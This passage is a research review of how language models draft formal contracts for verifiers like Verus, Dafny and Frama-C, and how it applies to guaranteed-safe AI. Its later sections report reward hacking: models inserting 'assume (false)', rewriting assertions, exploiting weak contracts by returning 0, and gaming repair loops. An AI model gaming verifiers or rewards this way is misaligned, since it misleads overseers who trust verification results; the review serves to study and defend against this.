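A draft that satisfies the top two rows is at least as strong as the reference, and one that satisfies the bottom two is at most as strong. If Verus proves all four, the contracts are equivalent. Suppose the draft for a maximum function requires only that r be at least as large as every element, while the reference also requires r to be in the list. Then Q ⇒ Q₀ is false, because returning 8 for [5, 3, 7] satisfies the draft but not the reference. The other three implications are true.

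The third check applies about 15 test cases per task: correct outputs, wrong outputs and invalid inputs.

| Outcome for the 7,081 accepted contracts | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| passed all three checks | 2,995 | 42.3% |
| flagged by at least one check | 3,790 | 53.5% |
| flagged by the comparison | 3,765 | 53.2% |
| flagged by the tests | 1,672 | 23.6% |
| flagged as vacuous | 104 | 1.5% |
| not flagged, but a check was incomplete | 296 | 4.2% |

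Strictly vacuous contracts were therefore rare overall, but one tool, AutoVerus, produced many of them. With GPT-4o and worked examples in the prompt, about 13% of its postconditions were always true, compared with 0.4% for another tool, StarVerus. AutoVerus still had the higher acceptance rate, at 77.0% compared with 73.4%. Its designers built it to prove contracts that someone else supplies, and Wang and colleagues adapted it to write them as well.

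Models that write assertions for circuits can also produce vacuity by inventing signals. *LLM Assisted Verification Assertion Generation* (2026) describes how an assertion can pass within a few clock cycles because its "if" part names an invented signal, which never switches on.

Not all of the 23.6% that failed a test were too weak. On average, accepted contracts rejected 95.8% of the wrong outputs but only 76.7% of the invalid inputs. A contract that accepts an invalid input requires the code to handle more inputs, and Verus had already proved that the code meets that requirement.

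Passing the tests was also weak evidence that a contract matched its reference. Of the 4,749 contracts that passed every available test, Verus proved 63.2% equivalent to their references and 78.7% at least as strong. When the researchers deliberately loosened 415 postconditions, the tests detected 334 of the changes. *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard* (Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi, 2026) likewise found that adding automatically generated tests to hand-prepared ones exposed wrong contracts that would otherwise have counted as correct. None of the 24 models in that study got all 40 tasks right.

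### What a failed comparison shows

More than half of the flagged contracts, 2,083, failed only the comparison. In these cases Verus could not prove an implication, but the implication may still be true. The best model in Yang and colleagues' study similarly missed proofs for most of the expert-written specifications.

An implication between postconditions can also fail even when the contracts don't differ in practice, because Wang and colleagues compare postconditions on all inputs, including those that both preconditions exclude. Suppose both contracts require x ≥ 0, and one has the postcondition r = x while the other has r = |x|. The contracts agree on every allowed input, but neither postcondition implies the other, because for x = −1 the first requires r = −1 and the second requires r = 1.

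About 1,700 contracts, or 24% of those accepted, have firmer evidence against them, either a specific failing case or a proof of vacuity. The true share that differ from their references must be between 24% and the 53.5% that at least one check flagged.

A real difference may also come from an error in the reference. Of the 3,765 contracts that failed the comparison, Verus proved 1,599 to be at least as strong as their references and only 599 to be at most as strong. For example, the function in the min_array task returns the smallest element of an array. Eleven accepted contracts from five models required the result to be in the array, but the reference did not. According to a comment in the file, the omission came from translating the task from Dafny. The researchers added the missing clause to the reference, and Verus then proved 10 of the 11 contracts equivalent to it.

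They went on to search for other suspicious references, such as vacuous ones and those for which several models had written a stronger contract. This search selected 61 of the 762, and reviewers found candidate defects in 36:

| Candidate defect in the reference | Number |
|---|---|
| a missing guarantee | 20 |
| a wrong condition, such as an incorrect range | 7 |
| a vacuous contract | 6 |
| a property that Verus contracts can't express | 3 |

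The researchers picked the 61 references because they looked suspicious, so 36 out of 61 does not estimate the defect rate for the whole benchmark. The defects are only candidates, because the reviewers compared each reference with its code and not with the original requirement. Still, the 36 make up almost 5% of the benchmark, and nobody reviewed the other 701 references.

*ExVerus* (2026) reports a similar problem in a set of tasks translated from Dafny to Verus, many of which had preconditions or postconditions that made the programs trivial to verify. A language model judged each task five times, and only 67 tasks passed the majority vote.

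### Files without a postcondition

A verifier also accepts files that contain no postcondition at all. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, measured how often this happened in a pipeline from 2025 in which a language model writes Dafny code and a compiler turns it into Python. They reproduced the pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and applied a check that they call the ensures-binding gate. The gate assumes that a separate specification file defines what a correct answer is, for example with a predicate named MaxCorrect. A function passes if it meets two conditions:

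1. It has at least one postcondition.
2. At least one of its postconditions mentions a predicate or function from the specification file.

The gate only looks up names, so it takes less than ten milliseconds but can wrongly reject or accept a postcondition. It rejects the postcondition "result = 2 × x" even if that is exactly what the function should guarantee, and it accepts one that mentions MaxCorrect even if MaxCorrect requires only that the result be at least 0.

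| Benchmark | Samples that Dafny accepted | Accepted samples with any postcondition | Accepted samples that passed the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 99.1% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| LeetCodeDataset | 97.2% | 9.6% | 2.7% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 92.2% | about 11% | 2.3% |

Most of the gap between 99.1% and 1.9% arises because the pipeline never asked for postconditions. The example in its prompt is a function without one, followed by test cases that Dafny assumes during verification and checks only when the program runs. Claude followed the example, and 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval samples had no postcondition. Dafny still proved properties such as termination for these samples, but not that the functions return the right answer. Another 3.4% had a postcondition that mentioned nothing from the specification file, though some of those may have been exact. The 1.9% is therefore weak evidence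 of how well Claude writes contracts, but advertising this pipeline's output as 99.1% verified would be misleading.

Vempaty and colleagues' own pipeline enforces the gate, so every component it labels as verified has passed it. They used the pipeline to write Rust programs and ran hidden tests on the programs whose components were all verified. Of 1,080 such programs for MBPP-Rust, a set of short tasks, 124 (11.48%) failed. For problems from VeriContest, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) failed.

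A weak contract could explain such a failure, but so could a compiler that mistranslated the Dafny code, verified components that don't fit together, a bug in the code that passes data between the program and the tests, a test that expects the wrong answer, or a program that runs out of time. Vempaty and colleagues did not determine how many failures had each cause.

The failure rates also leave out every correct program with a weak contract. The researchers applied VeriContest's full evaluation, which includes Post2Exe, to the 1,316 VeriContest programs that passed the hidden tests. The evaluation requires a precondition equivalent to the reference's and a postcondition that accepts right outputs and rejects wrong ones. Of these programs, 535 (40.7%) passed. All 1,316 had already passed the verifier and the tests, so most of the others probably failed because of their contracts.

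### Contracts that are true but incomplete

Real software is harder to specify than contest problems. *POSTCONDBENCH* contains 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. A language model writes a set of postconditions for each method, and the benchmark checks them at runtime instead of proving them. It first runs the project's tests on the original method, which should never violate a postcondition. Then it runs about 24 faulty versions of the method, each of which should violate at least one.

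| Model | Never violated by the original method | Also rejected every faulty version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 21.4% | 9.4% |

Claude wrote more postconditions than GPT-5 that were true of the original method, but only a third of those sets of postconditions rejected every faulty version, compared with about half of GPT-5's. A model can avoid false postconditions by writing weak ones. Long methods were especially difficult. When Claude saw only the code, it wrote a fully successful set for 38.8% of methods under 20 lines but only 7.6% of those with 40 lines or more.

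The benchmark's creators also examined 50 cases in which GPT-5's or Claude's postconditions were true but failed to catch a faulty version of the code. In 39 of them (78%), the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, for example by checking only its type or a broad range. In eight, they left out part of an object's state. More than a third of the 50 cases involved a simple return value such as a number, so complicated outputs don't fully explain the failures.

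Silva and colleagues found a lower rate for simpler tasks in their study of Dafny contracts. GPT-4 and PaLM-2 wrote 218 of the contracts, and 51 of these (23%) allowed more than one output for some input. For the other 167, Dafny proved from the contract alone that two calls with the same input always return the same result.

Most of the study's other contracts also allowed more than one output, but they came from VeriEquivBench, for which a language model was asked to write a strong and a weak contract for each problem. Because some contracts were meant to be weak, the study's overall figure of 85% doesn't measure how often models write weak contracts unintentionally. But even among the single-function files labeled "strong", 252 of 359 allowed more than one output. A review of ten contracts that were labeled "weak" but were exact found that, for five of them, the "strong" contract for the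 same problem had no postcondition.

Hillel Wayne, a consultant who specializes in formal methods, sees the same tendency in models of whole systems. In *LLMs are bad at vibing specifications* (March 2026), he argues that language models write "obvious properties". His main example is a public project for sharing security data, with an AI-written specification in Alloy. It defines when a computer may import a snapshot of data:

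canImport = the policy allows unsigned imports, or the snapshot is signed.

The specification then asserts that a computer can't import an unsigned snapshot if the policy forbids it, and that it can import a signed one. Both assertions follow from the definition alone. They would catch some mistakes in the definition, such as "and" in place of "or", but they don't test how the system behaves. For example, the specification stores each snapshot's signatures separately from the field that marks it as signed, and nothing connects the two. A snapshot with no signatures can therefore count as signed, and both assertions still hold.

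Wayne finds such properties in almost every AI-written specification he sees. He finds that these specifications lack properties that can fail because of concurrency or an event several steps earlier. He and a client had recently tried and failed to get Claude to write a good property about what must eventually happen. He also describes a more demanding specification that an expert produced with AI, so the user's skill may matter as much as the model's. These are one practitioner's observations from March 2026, and Wayne warned that they might be obsolete by June.

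### Contracts that copy a bug

The studies above mostly gave the models working code, or no code at all. People verify programs because they don't know whether the code works, and a model that reads faulty code may write a contract to match it. Suppose a function should return the maximum of a list but returns the minimum, because the programmer wrote < instead of >. A model that trusts the code might write:

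r is at most every element and is in the list.

The faulty function meets this contract, which allows exactly one output for every nonempty list. The contract passes a vacuity check, and any mutant that returns a different element fails verification. One test based on the requirement, which expects 7 for [5, 3, 7], would expose the mistake.

Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026). They collected 500 correct and 903 incorrect C programs that people had submitted to programming contests. They gave GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v4-pro each program and its problem statement, and asked them to write a contract without telling them whether the program was correct. Frama-C, a verifier for C, then tried to prove that the program met the contract. If the program is incorrect and the contract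 is faithful, the proof should fail.

The proof succeeded for 185 of the 2,709 contracts written for incorrect programs. The researchers used the contests' test cases to decide whether each of these contracts was misled, meaning that it followed the faulty code, or merely too weak to expose the bug:

| Model | Incorrect programs that verified | Misled contract | Weak contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 83 | 48 | 35 |
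| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 69 | 36 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 33 | 27 | 6 |
| **Total** | **185** | **111 (60%)** | **74 (40%)** |

GPT-5.5 made the fewest such mistakes, but most of them were misled contracts. The automatic labels are approximate. People who classified 150 of the contracts by hand agreed with the labels moderately well (Cohen's kappa between 0.51 and 0.57, where 1 is perfect agreement). They also found more misled contracts than weak ones, 48 compared with 27.

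Incorrect programs verified far more often when they were simple. The proof succeeded in 60 of 216 cases (28%) for programs without branches or loops, but in only 5 of 921 (0.5%) for those with nested loops. The rate was lower because Frama-C could rarely prove anything about nested loops, even when the program was correct, not because the contracts were better. If models get better at supplying the loop invariants that such proofs need, more incorrect programs with loops may verify.

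Copying the code into the specification also makes the proof easier. One problem asks for the number of cells in a growing diamond and describes how each diamond extends the previous one. A correct program uses the formula 2n(n − 1) + 1. When GPT-5.5 was given only the code, it copied this formula into the postcondition, and Frama-C verified the program. When it was also given the problem statement, it defined the number step by step, as the statement does, and Frama-C could not prove that this definition agrees with the formula. Specifications written from the code alone offer the least protection against a bug in the code, but they verified more often. Across all three models, Frama-C verified 22.7% of the correct programs when the model was given only the code, and 18.5% when it was also given the problem statement.

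Models usually preserve the intended behavior when the code doesn't contradict it. In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave models 303 C functions with descriptions of what they should do, some in English and some as formal contracts. The models preserved the intended behavior in 92% of the preconditions and postconditions, but only 31.4% of the functions verified. Most errors came from the notation VeriFast needs to reason about memory.

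### How common each fault is

No study measured all three faults on the same contracts, and the shares have different denominators:

| Fault | Evidence | Share |
|---|---|---|
| vacuous | Verus proved that the contract allowed no input or every output | 1.5% of accepted contracts |
| possibly too weak | Verus could not prove the contract at least as strong as its reference | 31% of accepted contracts |
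| too weak, if only one answer is right | the contract allowed two outputs for the same input | 23% of GPT-4's and PaLM-2's Dafny contracts |
| too weak | true postconditions missed a faulty version of the method | 47% for GPT-5, 67% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| misled | an incorrect program verified against a contract that followed its bug | 4% of contracts written for incorrect programs |

Even if only a quarter of the "possibly too weak" contracts are too weak, those still outnumber the vacuous ones by about five to one. A tool that looks only for contracts that are always true or never apply would therefore miss most of the inadequate contracts. A pipeline that never requests postconditions is an exception, because counting the postconditions would reveal the fault.

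The 4% for misled contracts is low partly because most contracts in that study failed to verify for any program, correct or incorrect. Someone who relies on successful proofs needs to know how many of them are for incorrect programs. When the prompt included the problem statement and the code, 18.5% of the correct programs verified, as did 6.8% of the incorrect ones, counting both misled and weak contracts. If half of the programs were incorrect, about 27% of the successful proofs would be for incorrect programs. If one program in ten were incorrect, the figure would be about 4%.

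## What happens when the drafting model is optimized against the check

A developer can use the same check in three ways. In an audit, the developer uses it to sort drafts the model has already finished. In a repair loop, the model receives the check's verdict and revises its draft until a version passes. In training, the verdict serves as a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to produce more drafts like those that passed.

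A pass is stronger evidence in an audit than in a repair loop or in training, because in an audit the check had no influence on the draft. In a repair loop, a draft may pass because the model corrected the fault, or because the new version has a fault that the check misses. In training, if a fault passes once, the model may learn to repeat it on later tasks. In an internal audit by Vempaty and colleagues, about 27% of verified components failed the ensures-binding gate. They built the gate into their repair loop, so every component they ship passes it, including any whose postcondition merely names an always-true predicate.

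### Ten chances to pass

Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are weak, and a check rejects 90% of the weak drafts and accepts 95% of the good ones. If each draft is checked once, the check accepts 10 weak drafts and 855 good ones, so about 1.2% of the accepted drafts are weak.

Now suppose the model may revise and resubmit rejected drafts, up to ten attempts per draft. Its revisions change the text but not the quality, and each weak version has an independent 10% chance of passing. A weak draft fails all ten times with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so about 65 of the 100 weak drafts eventually pass. Nearly all the good ones pass too, and the weak share of passing drafts rises to about 65 out of 965, or 6.7%.

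| Attempts allowed | Weak drafts accepted (of 100) | Good drafts accepted (of 900) | Weak share of accepted drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 855 | 1.2% |
| 2 | 19 | 898 | 2.1% |
| 5 | 41 | 900 | 4.4% |
| 10 | 65 | 900 | 6.7% |
| 20 | 88 | 900 | 8.9% |

With unlimited attempts the share would reach 10%, the same as with no check at all.

This calculation assumes that if one draft for a task is weak, later drafts for that task will be too, as would happen if the model had misunderstood the requirement. If each draft instead has an independent 10% chance of being weak, the share stays at 1.2% however many attempts the model gets.

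The calculation also assumes that the check's misses are independent. A fixed set of tests gives the same verdict on two contracts with the same meaning, so rewording a weak contract would not help it pass. A language model acting as judge might change its verdict on a second reading. Misses can also become more likely with each attempt. If the feedback lists the failed tests, the model can fix only those cases and leave the contract weak elsewhere. If the check catches only 50% of weak drafts after the first rejection, almost every weak draft passes within ten attempts.

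If feedback turns half of the rejected weak drafts into good ones at each revision, only about 18 of the 100 pass while still weak. The weak share is then 1.8%, slightly higher than after a single pass, but almost all 1,000 tasks end with an accepted contract, whereas the single pass left 135 without one.

### What repair loops do to drafts

Some models alter the task even without a feedback loop. In *LiveFMBench*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) gave 15 language models C programs containing assertions and asked for the contracts and loop invariants that Frama-C needs to prove them. The models returned whole programs, so they could also change the code or the assertions. One assertion required every element of an array to be 0, and a model rewrote it to allow 1 as well.

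The researchers therefore counted a proof only if the code was unchanged and every original assertion remained. This lowered success rates by about 20% on average. For reasoning models on the older programs, the first-attempt rate fell from 38.1% to 30.8%. Not every change was an attempt to make the proof easier; one model turned a global variable into a macro, which made no difference to the proof. The test would also miss some ways of gaming the verifier, such as adding a precondition that is always false, which leaves the code and assertions intact.

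The same study found that feedback can help more than extra attempts. DeepSeek-V3.2 solved 25.8% of the newer programs in five independent attempts and 57.5% in five rounds with feedback from the verifier. However, these figures measure how often it produced a proof, not how much the contracts require.

*SpecSyn* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does give the model feedback on strength. It tests each drafted contract on non-equivalent mutants of a C program, then shows the model the mutants that the contract fails to reject so that it can write a stronger contract. On 50 files averaging 456 lines, its recall against hand-written specifications was over 75%, the highest of the tools compared. Its specifications were enough to prove 1,022 of 1,421 target properties in open-source programs, compared with 883 for OpenAI's Codex. These results suggest that the feedback did more than help drafts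 reject SpecSyn's own mutants.

In other loops a person supplies the contract and the model writes the code, so the danger is that the model will weaken the contract. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, allow up to 20 attempts and apply three filters:

- A **comparison** requires every original precondition and postcondition to remain in the file.
- A **text search** rejects "assume", axioms and commands that turn verification off.
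- A **language model** looks for subtler changes, such as a rewritten predicate that is now always true.

The comparison isn't enough by itself, because adding a precondition can weaken a contract without removing anything.

AxDafny verified 56.4% of 250 contest problems, compared with 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. Breen and colleagues then ran the 127 verified programs for easy and medium problems on the contest's own tests. Of these, 38 passed and 89 ran out of time or memory. None gave a wrong answer, although those that ran out of time may have stopped before giving one. The contracts generally did not limit running time, so the loop could settle on slow programs that were easier to verify. Dafny's translation into Python also slowed the programs down.

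### When accepted drafts teach the model

*AlphaVerus* (Aggarwal, Parno and Welleck, 2024) gives an early example of gaming that spread from one round to the next. The system used Llama 3.1 70B to translate Dafny programs into Verus. Accepted translations became examples in the model's later prompts, so the system could improve without any change to the model.

When the researchers removed the filters and ran the system on 100 programs, one translation used "assume (false)", which makes any proof succeed. That translation became an example for the model, which soon used the statement in all its programs. After the researchers blocked the statement, the system produced trivial specifications and used a rarer debugging command that permits infinite loops.

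The full system searches for such commands and for trivial preconditions, and asks the language model whether each translation matches its source. It also prompts the model to write trivial programs that satisfy the translated specification, such as one that returns an empty array. If Verus accepts one, the system discards the translation. The run collected 247 accepted translations and 579 pairs of a specification and a program that exploited it. Several pairs may involve the same specification, so there may be fewer than 579 faulty specifications.

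Training the model itself can have a similar effect, even if the check is usually right. Suppose 1% of a model's drafts have a fault that the check never detects, and 9% have faults that it always detects. The other 90% are good, but the check rejects 5% of these because the verifier runs out of time. After each round, the developers train the model to reproduce the accepted drafts in the same proportions. The undetected fault occurs in 1.2% of accepted drafts after one round, about 13% after 50 rounds and 65% after 100. Real training algorithms are more complicated, but they also favor whatever earns the higher average reward.

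*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, a 2026 thesis, describes this kind of failure in code written for fixed contracts. A 7-billion-parameter model was trained to write Dafny code, with a full reward if the code verified and the contract was unchanged. The average reward on held-out problems rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. But some contracts were weak, and inspection of logged outputs showed that the model had learned to exploit them. One contract required only a result of at least 0, so the model returned 0. Another included a helper function that computed the answer, so the model called it.

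The check for changed contracts could not catch this, because the contracts were weak from the start. As a remedy, Claude Opus 4.5 rated 2,334 tasks for faithfulness, leaked answers and difficulty, and 1,149 were kept for further training.

### Rewarding stronger contracts

*SpecRL* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains models to add contracts and loop invariants to working Dafny programs. The reward depends partly on how many wrong outputs a contract rejects. To make the tests, a language model suggests inputs, the program computes the correct outputs, and the language model proposes wrong ones. For a program that finds the maximum of a list, the wrong outputs for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5] include 14 (the sum) and 100.

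SpecRL's reward has four parts: 0.05 if the output contains readable Dafny code, 0.15 if it compiles, 0.30 if it verifies, and up to 0.50 for the share of wrong outputs that the contract rejects. Under this scoring alone, a contract that guarantees nothing would get 0.50 for verifying, while a detailed contract that failed to verify would get only 0.20. SpecRL therefore gives zero to vacuous contracts and to any output that uses "assume" or changes the program.

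The researchers tested their largest model, with 7 billion parameters, on 232 contest programs from outside the training data. The scores are averages for a single attempt:

| | Before this training | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that verified | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Wrong outputs rejected | 18.2% | 24.3% |
| Contracts proved at least as strong as the reference | 2.9% | 5.9% |

SpecRL's reward did not include the comparison with the reference, so the increase is evidence of real improvement. The scores are still low. The second row is higher than the first, so it evidently includes contracts that did not verify.

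A further experiment, on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, showed signs of gaming. When the model was trained without the reward for verification, its contracts rejected 29.4% of wrong outputs, up from 22.2%, but fewer programs verified than before training. A contract can reject every wrong output by rejecting all outputs, as an always-false postcondition does. Requiring the program to meet the contract prevents this, but a contract that copies a bug in the program can still earn the full reward, because the program's own outputs count as right.

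Rewarding agreement with a reference contract has a different weakness, because an incomplete contract can earn the full reward. One function in the study reports whether an item is in a list. Its reference contract guarantees that a result of "true" is correct, but not that a result of "false" is. A model trained to match or exceed the reference added the missing guarantee only for the first item in the list. Its contract earned the full reward but rejected only five of eight wrong outputs, while SpecRL's contract rejected all eight.

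Newer work starts from a written problem instead of a program, so the model has no code to copy. In *AuXSpec*, Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained models to write Lean specifications with two versions of each postcondition, one suited to proofs and one that Lean can run on tests. Language models also judge whether the specification captures the requirement.

Several rules make the reward harder to game. Special-casing the test inputs earns nothing. A test counts only if it uses something the model wrote, which excludes tests that would pass regardless. A postcondition that just restates a solution algorithm earns 0.1. The researchers replayed the training data and found that a reward of 0.3 would have encouraged such postconditions on problems where no attempt fully succeeded, because the training algorithm compares each attempt with others at the same problem.

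This training raised the 27-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score on the VERINA benchmark from 57.3% to 91.9%. VERINA has its own reference specifications and tests, so the model did more than learn to satisfy the training check. Two of the researchers also reviewed 100 specifications that the trained models wrote and the check accepted. They confirmed 90, and the other ten all defined the valid inputs incorrectly. Determining whether training made the check less reliable would require comparing this 10% error rate with the rate among specifications accepted before training.

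### Shared blind spots

Adding another check helps less if both checks miss the same faults. Suppose a set of mutants and a set of tests each miss 10% of weak contracts. Only 1% of weak contracts pass both if the misses are independent, but 10% pass both if one misunderstanding causes all the misses.

This is a particular risk when one model writes the specification, the mutants and the tests. For example, if the model's specification for a search function fails to exclude −2 as an output, its mutants and tests may not include −2 as a wrong output either.

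Mistakes can also go undetected when one model drafts and another checks, as happened in the repair loop that produced *AuXSpec*'s training data. Kimi-K3 wrote the specifications and programs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash judged them. On the first attempt, 34.8% of the problems passed every stage, and 97.7% eventually passed, with up to 18 rounds of repair per component. Expert review and correctness proofs then found errors in 22 of 300 accepted problems. In nine of these, both versions of the postcondition contained the same misunderstanding, so a proof that they were equivalent could not expose it.

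Such proofs do catch other faults. Attempts to prove the two versions equivalent for all 3,037 problems exposed errors in 31 problems that had passed all the tests and judges. Most of these errors were in the version written for proofs, which the tests never ran.

Checks can also miss the same error even if they don't share a model. In *VerusEval*, Wang and colleagues used the reference program and contract to label the test cases, and the same contract for the logical comparison, so a mistake in that contract could affect both results.

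AlphaVerus uses one language model to translate, compare and search for exploits. If the model finds a trivial program that meets the contract, Verus still confirms this independently of the model. But a failed search could mean either that the contract is strong or that the model overlooked the same case twice.

### Checks outside the loop

The most direct safeguard is a check whose results never reach the drafting model or influence its training. *SpecRL* reports results from such a check in its comparison with references, and *AuXSpec* does so in its VERINA scores. The check becomes somewhat less useful if developers use it to choose between versions of a model. Huang and colleagues avoided this by choosing each version on separate validation programs before running the final benchmarks.

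Hiding a check's instructions offers less protection. *GRPO with State Mutations* (2026) rewards hardware test plans partly by the share of mutants they detect, and hides the judging model's prompts from the model being trained. That model can't copy the prompts, but it can still learn by trial and error what scores well.

Independent models or tools can supply different mistakes. The rule-based mutants in *POSTCONDBENCH*, for example, aren't affected by a language model's misreading of a requirement, though the rules don't take the requirement into account. The errors in *AuXSpec*'s accepted data show that using separate models is not enough, but they don't show how many more errors would have passed if one model had both written and judged the specifications. Measuring that would require running the same loop with and without an independent judge and having people review both sets of accepted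 drafts.

Human-made adversarial cases have worked well in audits, as the Codeforces hacks did for GPT-5.3-Codex's contracts. Such cases don't depend on any model to predict likely mistakes. If developers used the same hacks to compute a training reward, they would need new ones for the audit.

People can also review a random sample of accepted drafts. In the resubmission example, a sample of 100 would contain about one weak draft if the true share were 1.2%, and about seven if it were 6.7%. If reviewers recognize every weak draft, they would find four or more about 3% of the time in the first case and 91% in the second. A sample of this size could therefore show that a repair loop had made the check less reliable, even if every draft still passed it.

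## Applying the checks to safety specifications for AI systems

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) proposed that developers of sufficiently powerful AI systems should have to supply a quantitative guarantee of safety. They argued that testing can't provide one, because testers may overlook a serious failure. For example, ChatGPT went through months of evaluation before its release, but users got around its safety precautions within a day.

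### Specification, world model and verifier

A guarantee of this kind has three components:

- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable.
- A **world model** describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world.
- A **verifier** proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

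The world model lets the specification refer to people and objects. A robot's software receives sensor readings and sends motor commands. If a specification covers only those readings and commands, a robot could satisfy it and still hit someone standing in a sensor's blind spot. A world model relates the readings and commands to where people actually are, so the specification can directly forbid hitting them.

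The guarantee is only as good as this model. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple example of how errors in the model affect it. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a specification proved for n steps should hold in the real world with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

At one step per second, an eight-hour shift has 28,800 steps. For 99% confidence in the result over the whole shift, ε must be below about 1 in 2.9 million.

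Under the proposal, AI would do much of the drafting. Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of obtaining a specification from level 0 (none at all) to level 7 (everything that humans might want, in all contexts), according to how much safety each would provide if it worked. Hand-written specifications of limited properties are at level 3. At level 5, an AI system writes the parts of a specification and people audit every part. AI systems could also criticize proposed specifications, or look for cases where two candidates differ. Language models might write the world model too, as a program that people can read. People would then have to audit both the specification and the world model, and an error in either could make the proof worthless.

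### ARIA's Safeguarded AI program

Dalrymple launched a program based on similar ideas at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body. The program originally aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a verified "gatekeeper".

The program has since changed course. In November 2025 it dropped an £18 million phase that would have paid a team to develop specialized machine learning, because many of the capabilities the team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway (ARIA, 2025). The money went to software tools for modeling and proof. The revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, May 2026), adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the program now concentrates on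 making society more resilient.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the program has £59 million in total and a new director, Nora Ammann, with Dalrymple as technical advisor. It canceled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity, where eight projects share £22 million. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Ammann still lists robots that work among people as a possible application, but the program is due to end in 2027.

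Ammann expects that as proofs become easier to produce, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The program therefore also supports research on tools that show human auditors edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions. The checks for weak specifications have the same purpose.

### The robot arm, check by check

Consider the safety specification "the robot arm never moves while a person is within one meter". As a temporal formula, it is

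G(near → ¬moving).

The arm works in a fenced factory cell with a gate. A neural network plans its movements, and a short conventional program, the stop controller, halts the motor when someone comes too close. A language model has drafted the formula, a model of the cell, and a list of assumptions about the people in it.

Ordinary model checking finds the first problem, which occurs when someone walks up to the arm while it is moving. The arm needs half a second to stop, so it is still moving when the person crosses the one-meter line. At 1.6 meters per second a person covers 0.8 meters in half a second, so the controller must start braking when the person is 1.8 meters away. The proof now needs an assumption that nobody moves faster than 1.6 meters per second.

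Testing for impossible assumptions requires only the list of assumptions, so an engineer can do it before anyone has built the arm. Suppose the list includes these two:

- The fence keeps everyone at least 1.2 meters from the arm.
- In every work cycle, a worker puts a part in a tray 0.6 meters from the arm.

No execution satisfies both, so a verifier would accept any claim about the cell. A smoke test exposes this contradiction, but it wouldn't flag the speed limit, because some people walk slowly enough to meet it. An engineer who also tries particular cases will find that the assumptions exclude a worker who runs.

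Another fault can occur if the controller also operates the lock on the gate. Suppose the draft requires the arm to keep finishing parts. It also assumes that anyone who enters the cell eventually leaves, and that no one can leave while the gate is locked. A controller could keep the gate locked with a worker inside and stop the arm permanently. The assumption that everyone leaves would then be false, so the controller would no longer have to finish any parts. The safety formula would still hold because the arm would never move. Maoz and Ringert's well-separation check would report that the controller can make its own assumptions fail.

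The language model might repair the contradiction about the tray by deleting the tray. In the new model, the fence keeps everyone at least 1.2 meters away, so nobody ever comes near the arm. A vacuity check needs this model and a tool that can search it. The check replaces "moving" with "true", which gives G ¬near, and reports that this stricter formula also holds. The engineer must then check whether people ever enter the cell. If a technician opens the gate to clear jams, the model is wrong, and the proof doesn't cover the times when the technician is in danger.

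Once the model includes the technician, the formula may be nonvacuous and still leave much of the arm unconstrained. To measure coverage, the engineer changes one part of the modeled system at a time. The formula still holds when the engineer changes the gripper to open in mid-swing, because the formula refers only to distance and movement. But a heavy part released at full speed can fly much farther than one meter. The gripper appears on the list of uncovered parts, and the engineer can add a requirement for it.

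Mutation testing needs code that has been proved to meet its specification. The stop controller can have such a proof, even though the neural network doesn't. Suppose the controller keeps the arm still until someone presses a reset button. A mutant that skips this wait also passes verification, because the formula allows the arm to move again as soon as the worker has stepped back. If the reset button is there for safety, the specification is missing a requirement.

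The engineer can also test the formula on outcomes that people have labeled as acceptable or unacceptable. Two examples show faults in opposite directions:

- The arm swings a three-meter steel bar and hits a worker standing two meters away. The formula allows this because the worker is not within a meter of the arm.
- A worker's sleeve catches on the stopped arm, and the arm slowly backs away to free it. The formula forbids this because the worker is near.

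The formula is therefore too weak in the case of the steel bar and too strong in the case of the worker with the caught sleeve. Strengthening it to cover the bar would not help the worker.

Comparing the draft with a trusted reference specification could expose an ambiguity in the English sentence, which doesn't specify where on the arm to measure from. The language model's draft might measure from the base, while the reference measures from the nearest point of the arm. If a person is 1.5 meters from the base and 0.6 meters from the outstretched gripper, the draft allows the arm to move but the reference forbids it.

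### Which of these inputs exist

The robot arm is a favorable case. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the user and the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Most of the checks would have little to work with:

| Check | What it needs | Robot arm | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
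| impossible assumptions | assumptions in formal language | a short list about people and equipment | would have to describe how users act on advice |
| vacuity | a model that a tool can search | engineers can build one of the cell | would have to predict the effects of advice |
| coverage | a model of the system's parts | possible for most parts except the neural network | few parts have a known, separate job |
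| mutation | code that provably meets the specification | the stop controller | no proof to run again |
| labeled outcomes | cases that people have judged | accident reports and simulated runs | people can judge answers, but not always agree |
| reference | a trusted formal specification | safety standards, but in ordinary prose | none |

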